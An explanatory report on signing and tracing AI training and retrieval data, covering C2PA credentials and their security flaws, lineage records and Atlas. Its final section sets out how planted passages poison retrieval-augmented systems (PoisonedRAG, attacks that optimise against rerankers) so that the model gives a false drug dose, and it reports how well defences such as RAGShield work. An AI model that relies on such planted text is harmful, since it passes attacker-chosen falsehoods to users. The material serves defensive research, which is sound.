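A model's credential can list the training data among its ingredients. C2PA illustrates this with a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. Its ingredients include the file that describes the network's structure, the file that contains its parameters, and the archive of training data. The credential for a checkpoint saved partway through training can list the previous checkpoint and the dataset used. An auditor who suspects a dataset can then find the first checkpoint it could have affected. For an adapter, a small add-on network that customises a larger model, the ingredients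 are the larger model and the fine-tuning data.

The signature on a dataset's credential belongs to whoever assembled the dataset. If the hospital's chart has no credential of its own, its entry in the list proves that the assembler included this exact file, but not that the hospital drew the chart. If the chart does have a credential, a validator can check that credential too, and has had to since version 2.1 of the specification. The origin premise is therefore much stronger for a dataset whose items have their own credentials than for one signed only as a whole.

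### Plain text

Pretraining corpora consist mostly of text, and credentials for text arrived late. In a January 2025 information sheet on content credentials, the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts described text as the least tested format. C2PA's machine-learning guidance assumes that a manifest can't be embedded in a text dataset, so it puts the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file that points to the dataset. Anyone who copies the dataset without the sidecar loses the record.

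With version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) extended manifests to plain text documents. Version 2.4 offers three methods, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, which documents software from a company that contributes to the standard:

- A web page can include the manifest in its header, or link to a manifest stored elsewhere.
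- A file that allows comments or a header block, such as program code or Markdown, can hold a marked block with the manifest or a link to it.
- Any other text can end with a run of invisible characters that encode the manifest.

The invisible characters survive copying and pasting. *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another program for this method, explains that a validator removes them, converts the visible text to a standard form and then computes the hash. The conversion is needed because computers can store a letter such as "é" in more than one way. The credential comes at the end of the text, so copying only the sentence about the dose leaves it out. If someone copies everything and inserts a false sentence, the hash will no longer match. C2PA intends this method only for cases where no other is feasible.

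These methods are designed for single documents. A fine-tuning set in JSON would probably still need a sidecar, because JSON doesn't allow comments. Programs that clean text for a corpus may also delete invisible characters, which is a problem of lineage.

If the stranger's comment is part of the same file as the hospital's article, it breaks the page's credential, and signing the page again would cover the false dose too. The hospital would do better to sign only the article and load the comments from a separate file. It may also be possible to separate paragraphs within one file. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes how a credential can mark specific paragraphs of a document that AI has affected, and a similar mark for paragraphs by outsiders would let a corpus builder leave them out.

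### Who signed it, who made it, and whether it is true

People often confuse three claims about a file with a credential: that a certain key signed it, that a certain person or organisation made it, and that its content is true. A valid credential is strong evidence that the key signed the file. Whether it is also evidence of who made the file depends on who controls the key and what they use it for. It is not direct evidence that the content is true, as C2PA acknowledges. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is good or bad, beyond checking that it is correctly formed, unaltered and associated with the file.

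If an employee types the false dose into the hospital's signed article, the first two statements are true and the third is false. An outsider could also write a false article and sign it with their own certificate, and the credential would accurately identify the attacker's key. A developer who admits anything with a trusted signature would take this article. Admitting only listed sources would keep it out, and the signature is useful because it lets the developer apply such a list.

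A manifest can also mislead by omission. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an open AI model and added an invisible watermark to each to identify it as AI-generated. They then signed the images with manifests that described an ordinary edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin. The signatures were valid because C2PA does not require this field. By checking the watermark and the manifest together, the researchers could detect the contradiction, and they classified all 3,500 of their test images correctly, including compressed and cropped ones.

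That perfect score applies to images that the researchers had watermarked themselves, and the method does not work on images from a generator that adds no watermark. The researchers also signed the manifests with a certificate they had issued themselves, so a validator that required C2PA's trust list would have rated the manifests valid but not trusted. To get a trusted rating, an attacker would need an approved program that signs such images without recording their AI origin.

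A photograph of a screen is a harder case. If someone displays a forged hospital dosing chart and photographs it, the camera did take and sign the photograph, but the hospital never issued the chart. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection in September 2026, when Apple published the design of Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs pixel data at the sensor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a depth check that can distinguish a three-dimensional subject from an image on a screen. C2PA's threat model also includes an attacker who feeds false data to a camera's processor in place of the image from the lens.

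Even a perfect depth check would not keep out poisoned photographs, because a poisoned photograph can be genuine. The patch that triggered the BadNets backdoor could be a sticker on a real object. A dataset can also pair a genuine photograph with a false caption. The camera signs the picture, but the caption usually comes from a web page or a contractor, so the camera's credential does not protect against relabelling.

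A genuine image can also lose its credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a manifest may disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. C2PA acknowledges that its signatures do not protect against complete removal of the manifest. If the hospital's chart loses its manifest, the chart still came from the hospital and the dose is still right, but a validator can no longer establish who signed it.

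The NSA information sheet warns that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people may withhold it for privacy or lack the technology to record it. This is good advice for judging a single picture. A developer choosing among billions of files can leave out unsigned ones without concluding that they are false, but this also excludes honest sources that do not sign.

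Credentials are much better for choosing which pictures to admit than for choosing which to exclude, because an attacker can remove them. If a developer tries to exclude pictures whose credentials declare them AI-generated, an attacker can get past the filter by stripping the credential. But if the developer admits only pictures signed by listed sources, stripping credentials only causes honest data to be rejected.

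If a manifest is stripped from a file, C2PA's soft binding can lead to a stored copy of it. The soft binding is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content, and C2PA calls a credential with this backup "durable". A fingerprint has the same weakness as a perceptual hash, so an attacker may be able to make a poisoned image match a legitimate manifest. A developer who recovers a manifest this way should use it to find the original file, then download and verify that file instead of using the stripped copy.

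### The 2026 security analysis

A credential is only as useful as the program that checks it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether C2PA's specifications and products meet their own security goals. The group came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the NSA. Their full paper examines version 2.2 of the specification, and a shorter summary applies the findings to versions 2.2 to 2.4.

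They read C2PA as promising that a validator can detect tampering with a credential and changes to a file outside the excluded byte positions (*E* above). They argue that any such system should also ensure that signer and validator agree on the time of signing, that validators agree with one another, and that no bit of the file can change unnoticed. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of these five goals. The cryptography is well tested, and the faults are in how the specifications and products use it.

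**Revocation.** When someone steals a signing key, the certificate authority can revoke the key's certificate. C2PA lets validators skip checking for revocation, out of concern for privacy. The only method it permits is OCSP, in which the validator asks an online service about a particular certificate. C2PA forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that these are better for privacy.

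They illustrate the result with the Nikon Z6 III camera. Adam Horshack showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. C2PA had certified both tools as conforming to its standard, and neither reported the revocation.

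A training pipeline that skips the check would keep admitting whatever an attacker signed with a stolen key. Each poisoned item would have an apparently good record and would count towards *r* in the sum from the opening section. C2PA lets signers record a certificate's status at the time of signing, but this cannot reveal a theft discovered later, so the developer has to check again shortly before training. OCSP may be impractical for a large collection. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) mentions a privacy measure that gives every photograph its own certificate, so checking a million photographs could require a million queries. A downloadable list of revoked certificates would suit a training pipeline far better.

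**Timestamps.** Revoking a certificate also casts doubt on legitimate files signed with the same key. C2PA addresses this with trusted timestamps. An independent authority confirms when a file was signed, so files signed before the key was stolen can remain valid. However, the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on an image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

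An honest timestamp authority confirms only the current time, so replacing a file's timestamp with a new one from such an authority should make the file look newer than it is. A developer who kept only files dated before a break-in might then discard good ones. A forged file with a falsely early date would be more dangerous, but creating one should require an authority that is dishonest or has a wrong clock. The developer has better evidence of a file's age if their own archive recorded when the file arrived.

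**Excluded bytes.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro places a photograph's GPS location among the excluded bytes. The exclusion lets people remove private details later without breaking the signature. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without any warning. Version 2.2 also allows hashes to exclude a file's standard metadata sections, which may hold titles, captions and keywords. If a developer used that text as labels, an attacker could relabel signed pictures without invalidating any signature. The effect would be the same as in Dahme's experiment with the truck recordings. A pipeline should therefore take labels only from parts of the file that the hash covers.

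**Disagreement between validators.** Tools disagreed about several files, including the Nikon image, and in some cases about whether AI had generated an image. The specification itself allows different results when a validator encounters a construct from a version it does not support. The validator may ignore that construct and process the rest, or it may report that the provenance of the whole file is unknown. Two developers who filter the same crawl with different validators could therefore end up with different datasets, and an attacker only has to pass the validator that the target uses. A record of the filtering should name the validator, its version and its trust list.

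**Expiry.** C2PA states that anyone can validate a manifest indefinitely, even after the certificate expires. This requires a trusted timestamp showing that the signer used the certificate while it was valid, but timestamps are optional. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

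A developer who rebuilds a dataset after a year could similarly lose good files. The simplest remedy is to validate each file on arrival and keep a signed record of the result. That result should remain valid after the certificate expires, but not if the certificate is revoked, so the record has to identify the certificate.

C2PA says its conformance programme helps ensure that products with its badge handle credentials accurately. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the programme certifies products without technical review and relies largely on what companies report about themselves. The badge therefore gives developers little reason to skip their own tests.

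C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. The researchers report that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence.

A developer training a model can check credentials more thoroughly than a newspaper reader can. The developer can use one validator with their own list of trusted sources, require revocation checks, and compute a separate hash over each whole file when it arrives. The validator should run on the developer's own machines because, as McCollum explains, public checking services receive the complete file and the user's network address. These measures would deal with most of the flaws when a supplier agrees to sign data to the developer's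 requirements. They help less with photographs from the open web, where manufacturers choose what to exclude from the hash and whether to add a timestamp. However it is configured, a validator cannot detect a stolen key before someone reports the theft.

### How much data has a credential

C2PA's membership grew from more than 200 in January 2025, according to the NSA information sheet, to more than 500 by July 2026, according to C2PA, which also reported over 6,000 affiliates. Adobe Photoshop supports credentials, as do some cameras from Nikon, Leica and Sony. Membership indicates an organisation's interest, but a member may sign everything it publishes or almost nothing. The coverage premise depends on the share of online files that have a credential, which the membership figures do not measure.

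Nemecek and colleagues cite one survey with measured results, in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 18% of the AI image generators they examined used C2PA-style labels and 38% had adequate watermarking. The share of AI-generated images with a label could be much higher or lower than 18%, because some generators produce far more images than others. The survey did not cover photographs or human writing, which matter more to a developer looking for reliable sources.

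Estimates of how often credentials get lost are also hard to find. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip its credential, but do not measure how often this happens. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that people can also change a file without updating its record.

In the 2023 check of Conceptual Captions, most of the surviving images no longer matched their hashes, which gives a rough idea of how often image files change online. If those images had carried credentials, their hard bindings would have broken too, unless each website's software had signed the new version. A soft binding might have led back to some of the original manifests.

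Existing corpora must contain almost no text with embedded credentials, because C2PA's methods for embedding a manifest in plain text date from 2026 and most archived web pages are older. A developer who admitted only text with an embedded credential would have to discard nearly all of Common Crawl.

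## Lineage: keeping the record through extraction, deduplication and rewriting

Even if the hospital signs its page, the signature does not cover the text that a language model trains on. Software extracts that text from the page, filters it, merges it and sometimes rewrites it, and most of these steps produce bytes that the hospital never signed. The lineage premise holds only if another record connects the final text to the original page.

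### Lineage as a graph

The usual vocabulary for such records comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the W3C, which sets many of the web's technical standards. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to describe, such as a web page or a file. An activity, such as a run of a filtering program, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an entity or activity.

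Lineage is then a directed graph whose arrows point back in time. Suppose *X*, a run of the extraction program, used the hospital's page *p* and generated the text *t*. The graph has an arrow from *t* to *X*, one from *X* to *p*, and one from *t* to *p* because *t* derives from *p*. Another arrow links *X* to an agent, such as the company that built the corpus. An auditor can follow the arrows in either direction, as in the graph of manifests that Stokes and colleagues proposed.

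Whoever writes the record has to decide whether to include the arrow from *t* to *p*, because the W3C standard does not define when a derivation exists. W3C points out that an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first, as when a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. In a large corpus, a deduplication program may read a billion documents and write out 600 million, and a record that lists every input as an ancestor of every output would not help in finding poison. The arrows have to connect individual documents or, better still, paragraphs.

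### From web page to training shard

Suppose the hospital signs the page that gives the correct dose, 5 milligrams, and one paragraph of that page ends up in a shard, one of the many files that make up a finished corpus. The order of the steps varies between developers.

The crawler downloads the page and stores the same bytes that the hospital signed, so a program can check the signature directly. If the page has no signature, an encrypted connection still authenticates the website to the crawler, but it leaves no proof that the crawler's operator could show to anyone else. Everyone who uses the page later has to trust the operator's record of its address.

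The extraction program keeps the paragraph but usually drops the page header, which may contain the web page's C2PA manifest. The signature covers the whole page, so it cannot verify the paragraph alone, even if its wording is unchanged. If the operator has kept the original page, an auditor can check its signature and rerun the extraction program to see whether it produces the same text. The hospital could also sign the root of a Merkle tree of its paragraphs, which would let an auditor verify each paragraph separately, but only if extraction preserved every character. Extraction often changes spaces and line breaks, so the hospital and the auditor would need to agree on a standard form of the text.

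Language and quality filters mostly keep or drop whole documents. If the operator hashed the extracted text, that hash still matches for every document that passes. But the records of surviving documents do not show what a filter removed. An insider could leave the false dose uncontradicted by deleting the pages that give the right one, and every remaining record would be accurate. To detect this, an auditor needs a list of the filter's inputs and the exact version of the filter.

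Deduplication removes repeated text. If 40 other sites have copied the hospital's paragraph, the deduplication program keeps one of the 41 identical copies, and not necessarily the hospital's. If the record has only the surviving copy's address, it may attribute the paragraph to a site that copies health pages to sell advertising. A developer who later excluded such sites would then lose good advice. Storing all 41 addresses with the surviving copy prevents this.

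The same solution is dangerous for near-duplicates. Many pipelines also merge documents that are almost identical, which they find by comparing short runs of words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of five-word runs in two documents, their similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose the stranger copies a 500-word article by the hospital, changes the dose from 5 to 50, and publishes the result. A 500-word text has 496 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle changes five of them. If no run occurs twice, *J* is 491/501, or about 0.98. Pipelines commonly merge documents with a similarity above about 0.8, so they would keep only one of the two articles. If a pipeline keeps the stranger's version and lists both addresses as sources, the record wrongly shows the hospital as a source of the false dose. A record should list as sources only the pages whose text is identical to the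 surviving copy, and list near-duplicates separately.

Some developers then have a language model rewrite the text, for example as a textbook passage or as questions and answers. The original publisher has neither seen nor signed the new text. In W3C's terms, the model is a software agent acting on the developer's behalf, and the prompt is its plan. A complete record needs the original paragraph, the model and the prompt, because a wrong dose could come from any of them. If the model supplied the dose from what it learned in training, the new sentence's ancestors arguably include the model's whole training corpus. The record can name the model, but tracing the dose through the model's weights to the web page it came from is far harder than following a pointer.

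During mixing, the developer combines web text with books, code and other sources, shuffles everything into shards, and often repeats the most valuable documents. Each shard gets a new hash, and a Merkle tree can link it to the hashes of the documents inside. The record should also include how many times each document is repeated, since a poisoned document that appears four times may have the effect of several poisoned documents.

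Tokenising converts the text into numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Many tokenisers are reversible, so an auditor can convert the numbers back into text and compare its hash with the recorded one. But developers usually pack tokens into fixed-length sequences that can start partway through one document and end partway through another, so the auditor also needs to know where each document begins. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that hashing is awkward for training sequences because two sequences with the same meaning can differ slightly in wording.

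### Publishers' signatures and operators' attestations

Once extraction has separated the text from the publisher's signature, the company or person who ran the pipeline has to vouch for it. An attestation is a signed statement that a step took place. The hospital signs *H*(*p*), the hash of its page. If *e* is the extraction program, the operator signs the three hashes

*H*(*p*), *H*(*e*), *H*(*t*),

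which together state that program *e* turned page *p* into text *t*. The attestation for the next step starts from *H*(*t*), and so on up to the finished shard.

Relying on the hospital's signature means trusting the hospital and its care of the key, while relying on a chain of attestations means trusting every operator in the chain. Any operator could change a dose from 5 to 50 and sign a statement that describes an ordinary extraction. The programs have to be trustworthy too, because if the extraction program contains hidden code that alters doses on the hospital's pages, an honest operator will sign a true statement about a poisoned text.

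Most proposals for AI pipelines borrow tools from software developers, who had this problem first. SLSA is a standard for recording how a program was built, including the inputs and settings. in-toto lets a pipeline's owner specify who should carry out each step and in what order, and lets others check that this happened. Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes using in-toto and Sigstore for statements about training. Each statement lists the datasets with their hashes and sampling policies, the training code, the software versions and the settings. It is tied to the hash of the finished model so that nobody can present it as describing a different model.

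*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that a signed SLSA record may establish how software was built, and an in-toto statement may establish that a step took place, but neither proves that the resulting system is safe.

Two parties can also sign the same record. In *Attestream* (2026), a system for selling data streams, the supplier and the customer both sign each delivery, so neither can later deny it. When the customer trains a model on the data, they register a record that points to the delivery and to any earlier version of the model. But the customer makes this record alone, so a customer who also trained on data from elsewhere could presumably leave that data out.

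### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system, developed at Intel Labs, that is meant to reduce how much anyone has to trust the operator. The system runs pipeline steps inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can issue a signed report on the software inside, so anyone reading it relies more on the processor's manufacturer than on the company that rents out the machine.

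A step in Atlas goes as follows:

1. A program called the attestation client checks the environment and hashes every input. It asks a verification service whether each input has a valid record.
2. While the step runs, the client records what happens to the data or, in training, to the model's weights and settings.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the environment. The record includes a hash of the attestation for each input, which links it to the previous step.
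4. The record goes into a log built as an append-only Merkle tree. The log also holds "golden values", which are the hashes of files and software known to be good.

A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the file with its golden value. It then checks that the expected software ran in the expected way, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. The prototype stores its records as C2PA manifests in an extended version of Sigstore's log.

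Atlas treats the companies that run pipelines, the sites that host datasets and models, and the producers of both as possible attackers. It trusts the operators of the log and the verifiers, and assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws. It excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. These exclusions are significant when the suspect owns the machines. Somebody also has to decide which values are golden, so Atlas still depends on the trust premise.

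Spoczynski and colleagues measured less than 8% extra training time in all their tests, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. They describe these results as preliminary. They tested fine-tuning on two models, the language model BERT and a program that ranks search results. Their security analysis reasons from the design, and they did not test it with an attack.

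The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of recording lineage for a web corpus. Atlas did not yet coordinate isolated environments across several machines, which pretraining would need. The Atlas paper also reports difficulties in extending hardware attestation to GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) connects Atlas to a faster program that checks models on a GPU. This speeds up hashing but does not by itself isolate the training run.

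The tests also tracked whole datasets and models, so the chain leads from a finished model only as far as a corpus. To get from the corpus to the hospital's paragraph, the operator still needs the kind of document-level records that extraction and deduplication tend to destroy.

### Lineage as metadata

A simpler approach is to store lineage as ordinary metadata. OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, has each processing job report when it ran and which datasets it read and wrote. Other software can assemble these reports into a graph. Engineers mainly want the graph to find which job broke a table. It would also help them trace poisoned data, provided the attacker could not edit the reports, but the standard does not require anyone to sign them. Spoczynski and colleagues similarly criticise popular programs for logging training runs, such as Weights and Biases, because their metadata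 usually has no authentication.

Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing machine-learning datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) for version 1.1 recommends W3C's provenance vocabulary, which can describe a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example records who supplied each label in a collection of images. In fine-tuning data, the same field could identify the contractor who supplied each answer.

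A Croissant description is only as reliable as the person who writes it. In another of the specification's examples, a file's creator is given only as the text "Common Crawl Foundation", which anyone could type. File hashes are optional. MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with numbered versions, but advises leaving them out for files that are still changing. Mistakes are also easy to make. The specification's opening example gives two "sha256" values with 32 characters each, but a SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in hexadecimal. A program that checked those files against their listed hashes would reject them.

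MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata and that Common Crawl had adopted version 1.1. The 700,000 datasets include those using any version of Croissant, and version 1.1 was only weeks old, so few of them can have included its new provenance fields.

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. The two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover models and datasets. A dataset's entry in SPDX can give its name, version, sources and licence. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which Ecma International adopted as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), adds citations. According to OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released*, these record where each piece of information came from, how it was generated and who is responsible for it. Citations are useful because several tools often contribute to one list, and some of their entries are guesses. *From Agent Output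 to Authorized Transition* describes a program that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. They include the signature of the list's author, a hash of each model and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that they also include a group of entries covering the identity and provenance of datasets. None of this is mandatory. The guidance distinguishes the list's author from the component's producer. If an outside firm compiles the list from a finished model, the firm's signature proves who wrote the list, but the firm may have had no way to find out what the model was trained on.

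Existing licence metadata gives some reason for pessimism about lineage. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and the error rate for licences was above 50%. A second audit in 2024 covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. The restrictions were recorded at the source but lost on the way into the dataset, which is a failure of lineage.

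These figures concern licences, and a dataset with the wrong licence may still name its sources correctly. But a licence is one of the simplest facts to copy from one page to another, so the harder parts of the record are probably no more reliable. Bills of materials seem to have the same problem. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) reported that adoption had been slow and that many of the bills were incomplete or inaccurate.

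### Proving that a transformation took place

Cryptography may eventually make it unnecessary to trust the operator. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the hospital's text, the statement would be:

There is a page *p* with a valid signature from the hospital, and *e*(*p*) = *t*.

A reader with this proof would have to trust the hospital and the extraction program *e*, but not the operator. The hospital's signature would in effect cover the extracted text again.

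Such proofs have advanced furthest for images, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025). An early system, PhotoProof, could prove that someone had only cropped, rotated or brightened a signed photograph, but it took 306 seconds to produce a proof for a 128 by 128 pixel image. Its successor, ZK-IMG, was about 100 times faster and could handle high-definition images. A more specialised system for blacking out parts of a picture takes under a second to produce a proof and under a second to check it, even for ultra-high-definition images. VerITAS works with C2PA credentials, so a signed photograph remains verifiable after someone resizes it.

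Signing images and proving how they were edited could solve part of the problem with Conceptual Captions, where most of the surviving images no longer matched their hashes. A website that resized a signed image could have attached a proof that it had made no other change. But every website would have to do this, and few have any reason to.

For text corpora, the main gap is still the step from raw data to training data. Balan and colleagues found proofs for basic operations on tables, such as filtering, sorting and joining, but no system that covered the whole pipeline from raw data to model output. They suggest that each step could take the previous step's commitments as input and produce a proof that it processed them correctly. Proof systems for different steps often represent numbers differently, which makes the systems hard to connect.

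Computing time is another obstacle. If a filter uses an AI model to judge quality, proving that it worked correctly requires a proof of one model run for each document. In one of the experiments that Balan and colleagues review, a proof for nanoGPT, a very small language model, took 46 seconds. At that rate, a billion documents would take almost 1,500 years on one machine. Proofs of rewriting would take much longer, because rewriting uses a larger model and runs it again for every token of output. Proof systems have improved quickly, but they would have to become many thousands of times faster before a developer could use them on an entire corpus.

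For public web pages, a cheaper check is to repeat the step. An auditor with the stored pages and the same extraction program can process a random sample and compare the results. If the operator has secretly altered 250 documents out of a billion, the chance that a sample of *m* documents includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^*m*.

A sample of a million gives a 22% chance, and a sample of 12 million gives 95%. Extraction takes little enough compute that the auditor can repeat it on a sample of that size, without special hardware or cryptographic proof. Rewriting is harder to repeat because the auditor would need the same model, prompt and random seed, and even then small differences between chips can change the output.

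## Retrieval indexes: admitting and ranking passages by source

The operator of a retrieval index has much less lineage to keep than the builder of a pretraining corpus. The passages usually keep their original wording, and the operator can store the signed documents for comparison. But an attacker needs far fewer documents than in pretraining, often five and sometimes one.

### How a planted passage changes an answer

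A retriever converts the question and every passage in the index into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for a planted passage to work. The retriever has to pick it, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. They wrote each passage in two parts, one for each condition. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is a copy of the question, which makes the passage very similar to the question. The second part is about 30 words supporting the false answer. The attacker has a language model write this text, tests whether it produces the false answer, and tries again if it does not. This took about two GPT-4 queries on average. For the hospital's drug, a planted passage might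 begin "What is the usual starting dose?" and continue with a confident statement that it is 50 milligrams a day.

The researchers added five such passages per question to three databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions. Both parts of the passage mattered. On the Natural Questions database, passages that just repeated the question nearly always reached the model but changed only 3% of the answers. Passages with just the supporting text changed 69%, because the retriever failed to return many of them.

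The system in this test retrieved five passages, so the attacker's five could fill the whole context and leave the model no clean text to compare them with. The attack succeeded less often when the researchers retrieved more than five.

### Stronger attacks in 2026

Many systems now include a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that reranking considerably weakens older attacks, even if the reranker has never trained on an attack. They also appended the question to every candidate, so that attackers gained no advantage by copying the question into their own passages. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%.

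They then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. A language model writes an encyclopedia-style paragraph that states the false answer in its first sentence, adds plausible context and stays on topic. An optimisation program then changes a few characters, about 1% of the text, to raise the reranker's score. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded 68% to 89% of the time on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 50% to 59% of the time on MS MARCO, a collection of web documents. With a single planted passage, it succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

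The character changes require access to the reranker or to a similar public one. An attacker without either can skip that step, and attacks that skipped it still succeeded 63% to 70% of the time on Natural Questions.

These results come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models seem harder to mislead. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that five PoisonedRAG passages among ten candidates misled the old Llama-2-13B on 77% to 87% of questions, but GPT-4o on only 23% to 40%. The models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current systems may be lower. A stronger model has less of an advantage when the answer exists only in the index. If a planted passage misstates the hospital's own protocol, for example, the model has nothing in its training to compare it with.

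### Why an organisation's own index is the easiest case

All these attacks require the attacker to add text to the index. Anyone can do this if the index is built from Wikipedia or the open web, but an organisation that indexes its own documents can control who adds text.

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot on its protocols, drug lists and patient leaflets. These may amount to a few thousand documents by a few dozen people, all of whom the hospital knows and can give a signing key. Every document enters the index through one program, which can check the signature. If an old leaflet is unsigned, a pharmacist can read and sign it so that it can be admitted. The hospital doesn't need to judge whether strangers are trustworthy, because it can exclude everything they write.

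Such a rule does not stop insiders, whom Zou and colleagues also mention as a threat to private databases. An insider here is anyone with a valid key, including someone who stole it. A careless employee can do similar harm by signing a supplier's document without reading it.

### RAGShield step by step

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, designed a system of this kind for US government agencies. The paper exists in two quite different versions. The original is mainly about provenance, while the later one, subtitled *Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation in Government RAG Systems*, is mainly about checking numbers. The original design works as follows:

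1. A document arrives with a signed record, modelled on a C2PA manifest. The system verifies the signature before the document enters the index.
2. The system assigns the document to a trust tier according to its source, and each passage gets the tier's trust value, between 0 and 1.
3. When a user asks a question, the system ranks passages by similarity and trust together.
4. Each passage also has a label that shows how far the system trusts it, and the label passes on to any answer that uses the passage.

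The labels are based on taint tracking, a software security technique for following untrusted data through a program. Under the usual rule, a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. An answer about the drug that draws on both a signed protocol and an unsigned forum post would count as doubtful, and the chatbot could warn the user or withhold the answer. The labels also help an operator find the passage responsible for a wrong answer.

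The ranking formula is

score = similarity × trust^α,

where the operator chooses α. At α = 0 trust has no effect, and larger values give it more weight.

Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of 0.95 and a trust value of 0.1, while the hospital's signed passage has a similarity of 0.70 and a trust value of 0.8. At α = 1 the planted passage scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the signed one scores 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the signed passage wins easily. At α = 0.1 the scores are about 0.75 and 0.68, and the planted passage wins. The order changes where

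0.95 × 0.1^α = 0.70 × 0.8^α,

which gives α = ln(0.95/0.70) / ln(0.8/0.1), or about 0.15.

A planted passage can still reach the model when a signed passage ranks first. If the model receives the top five passages, five others must outrank the planted one to keep it out, and a small hospital index may not have five signed passages about one drug.

If similarity cannot exceed 1, as with the cosine similarity between two embeddings, the formula limits a passage's score however well the attacker writes it. At α = 1, a passage with trust 0.1 can score at most 0.1. The character changes that Yang and colleagues used could raise its similarity from 0.95 to at most 1, which would add only 0.005 to its score. Some retrievers, including PoisonedRAG's default, use a dot product, which can exceed 1, so an operator would have to rescale those scores before multiplying them by trust.

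At α = 1, a signed passage needs a similarity of only 0.12 to outrank the planted one, but it would also outrank an honest unsigned passage that answered the question perfectly. A high α therefore comes close to excluding unsigned passages, and may fill the context with signed text about something else.

Trust weighting does not protect against an insider in the same tier as the honest author. If the insider's passage has a similarity of 0.95 and a trust value of 0.8, it outranks the hospital's passage at every value of α.

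### What the test measured

Patil tested the original system with 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 queries. Signature checks alone stopped every attack by outsiders. Insiders succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, the same as with no defence, as one would expect if their signatures were valid. Checks on the content of new documents, used alone, reduced attack success to 0%.

The content checks alone stopped every attack in the main test, so the test cannot show that adding signatures or trust weighting made the system safer. Attack success stayed at 0% for every α from 0 to 3, including α = 0, which switches the weighting off. Zero successes in 200 queries is also compatible with a true success rate of almost 2%.

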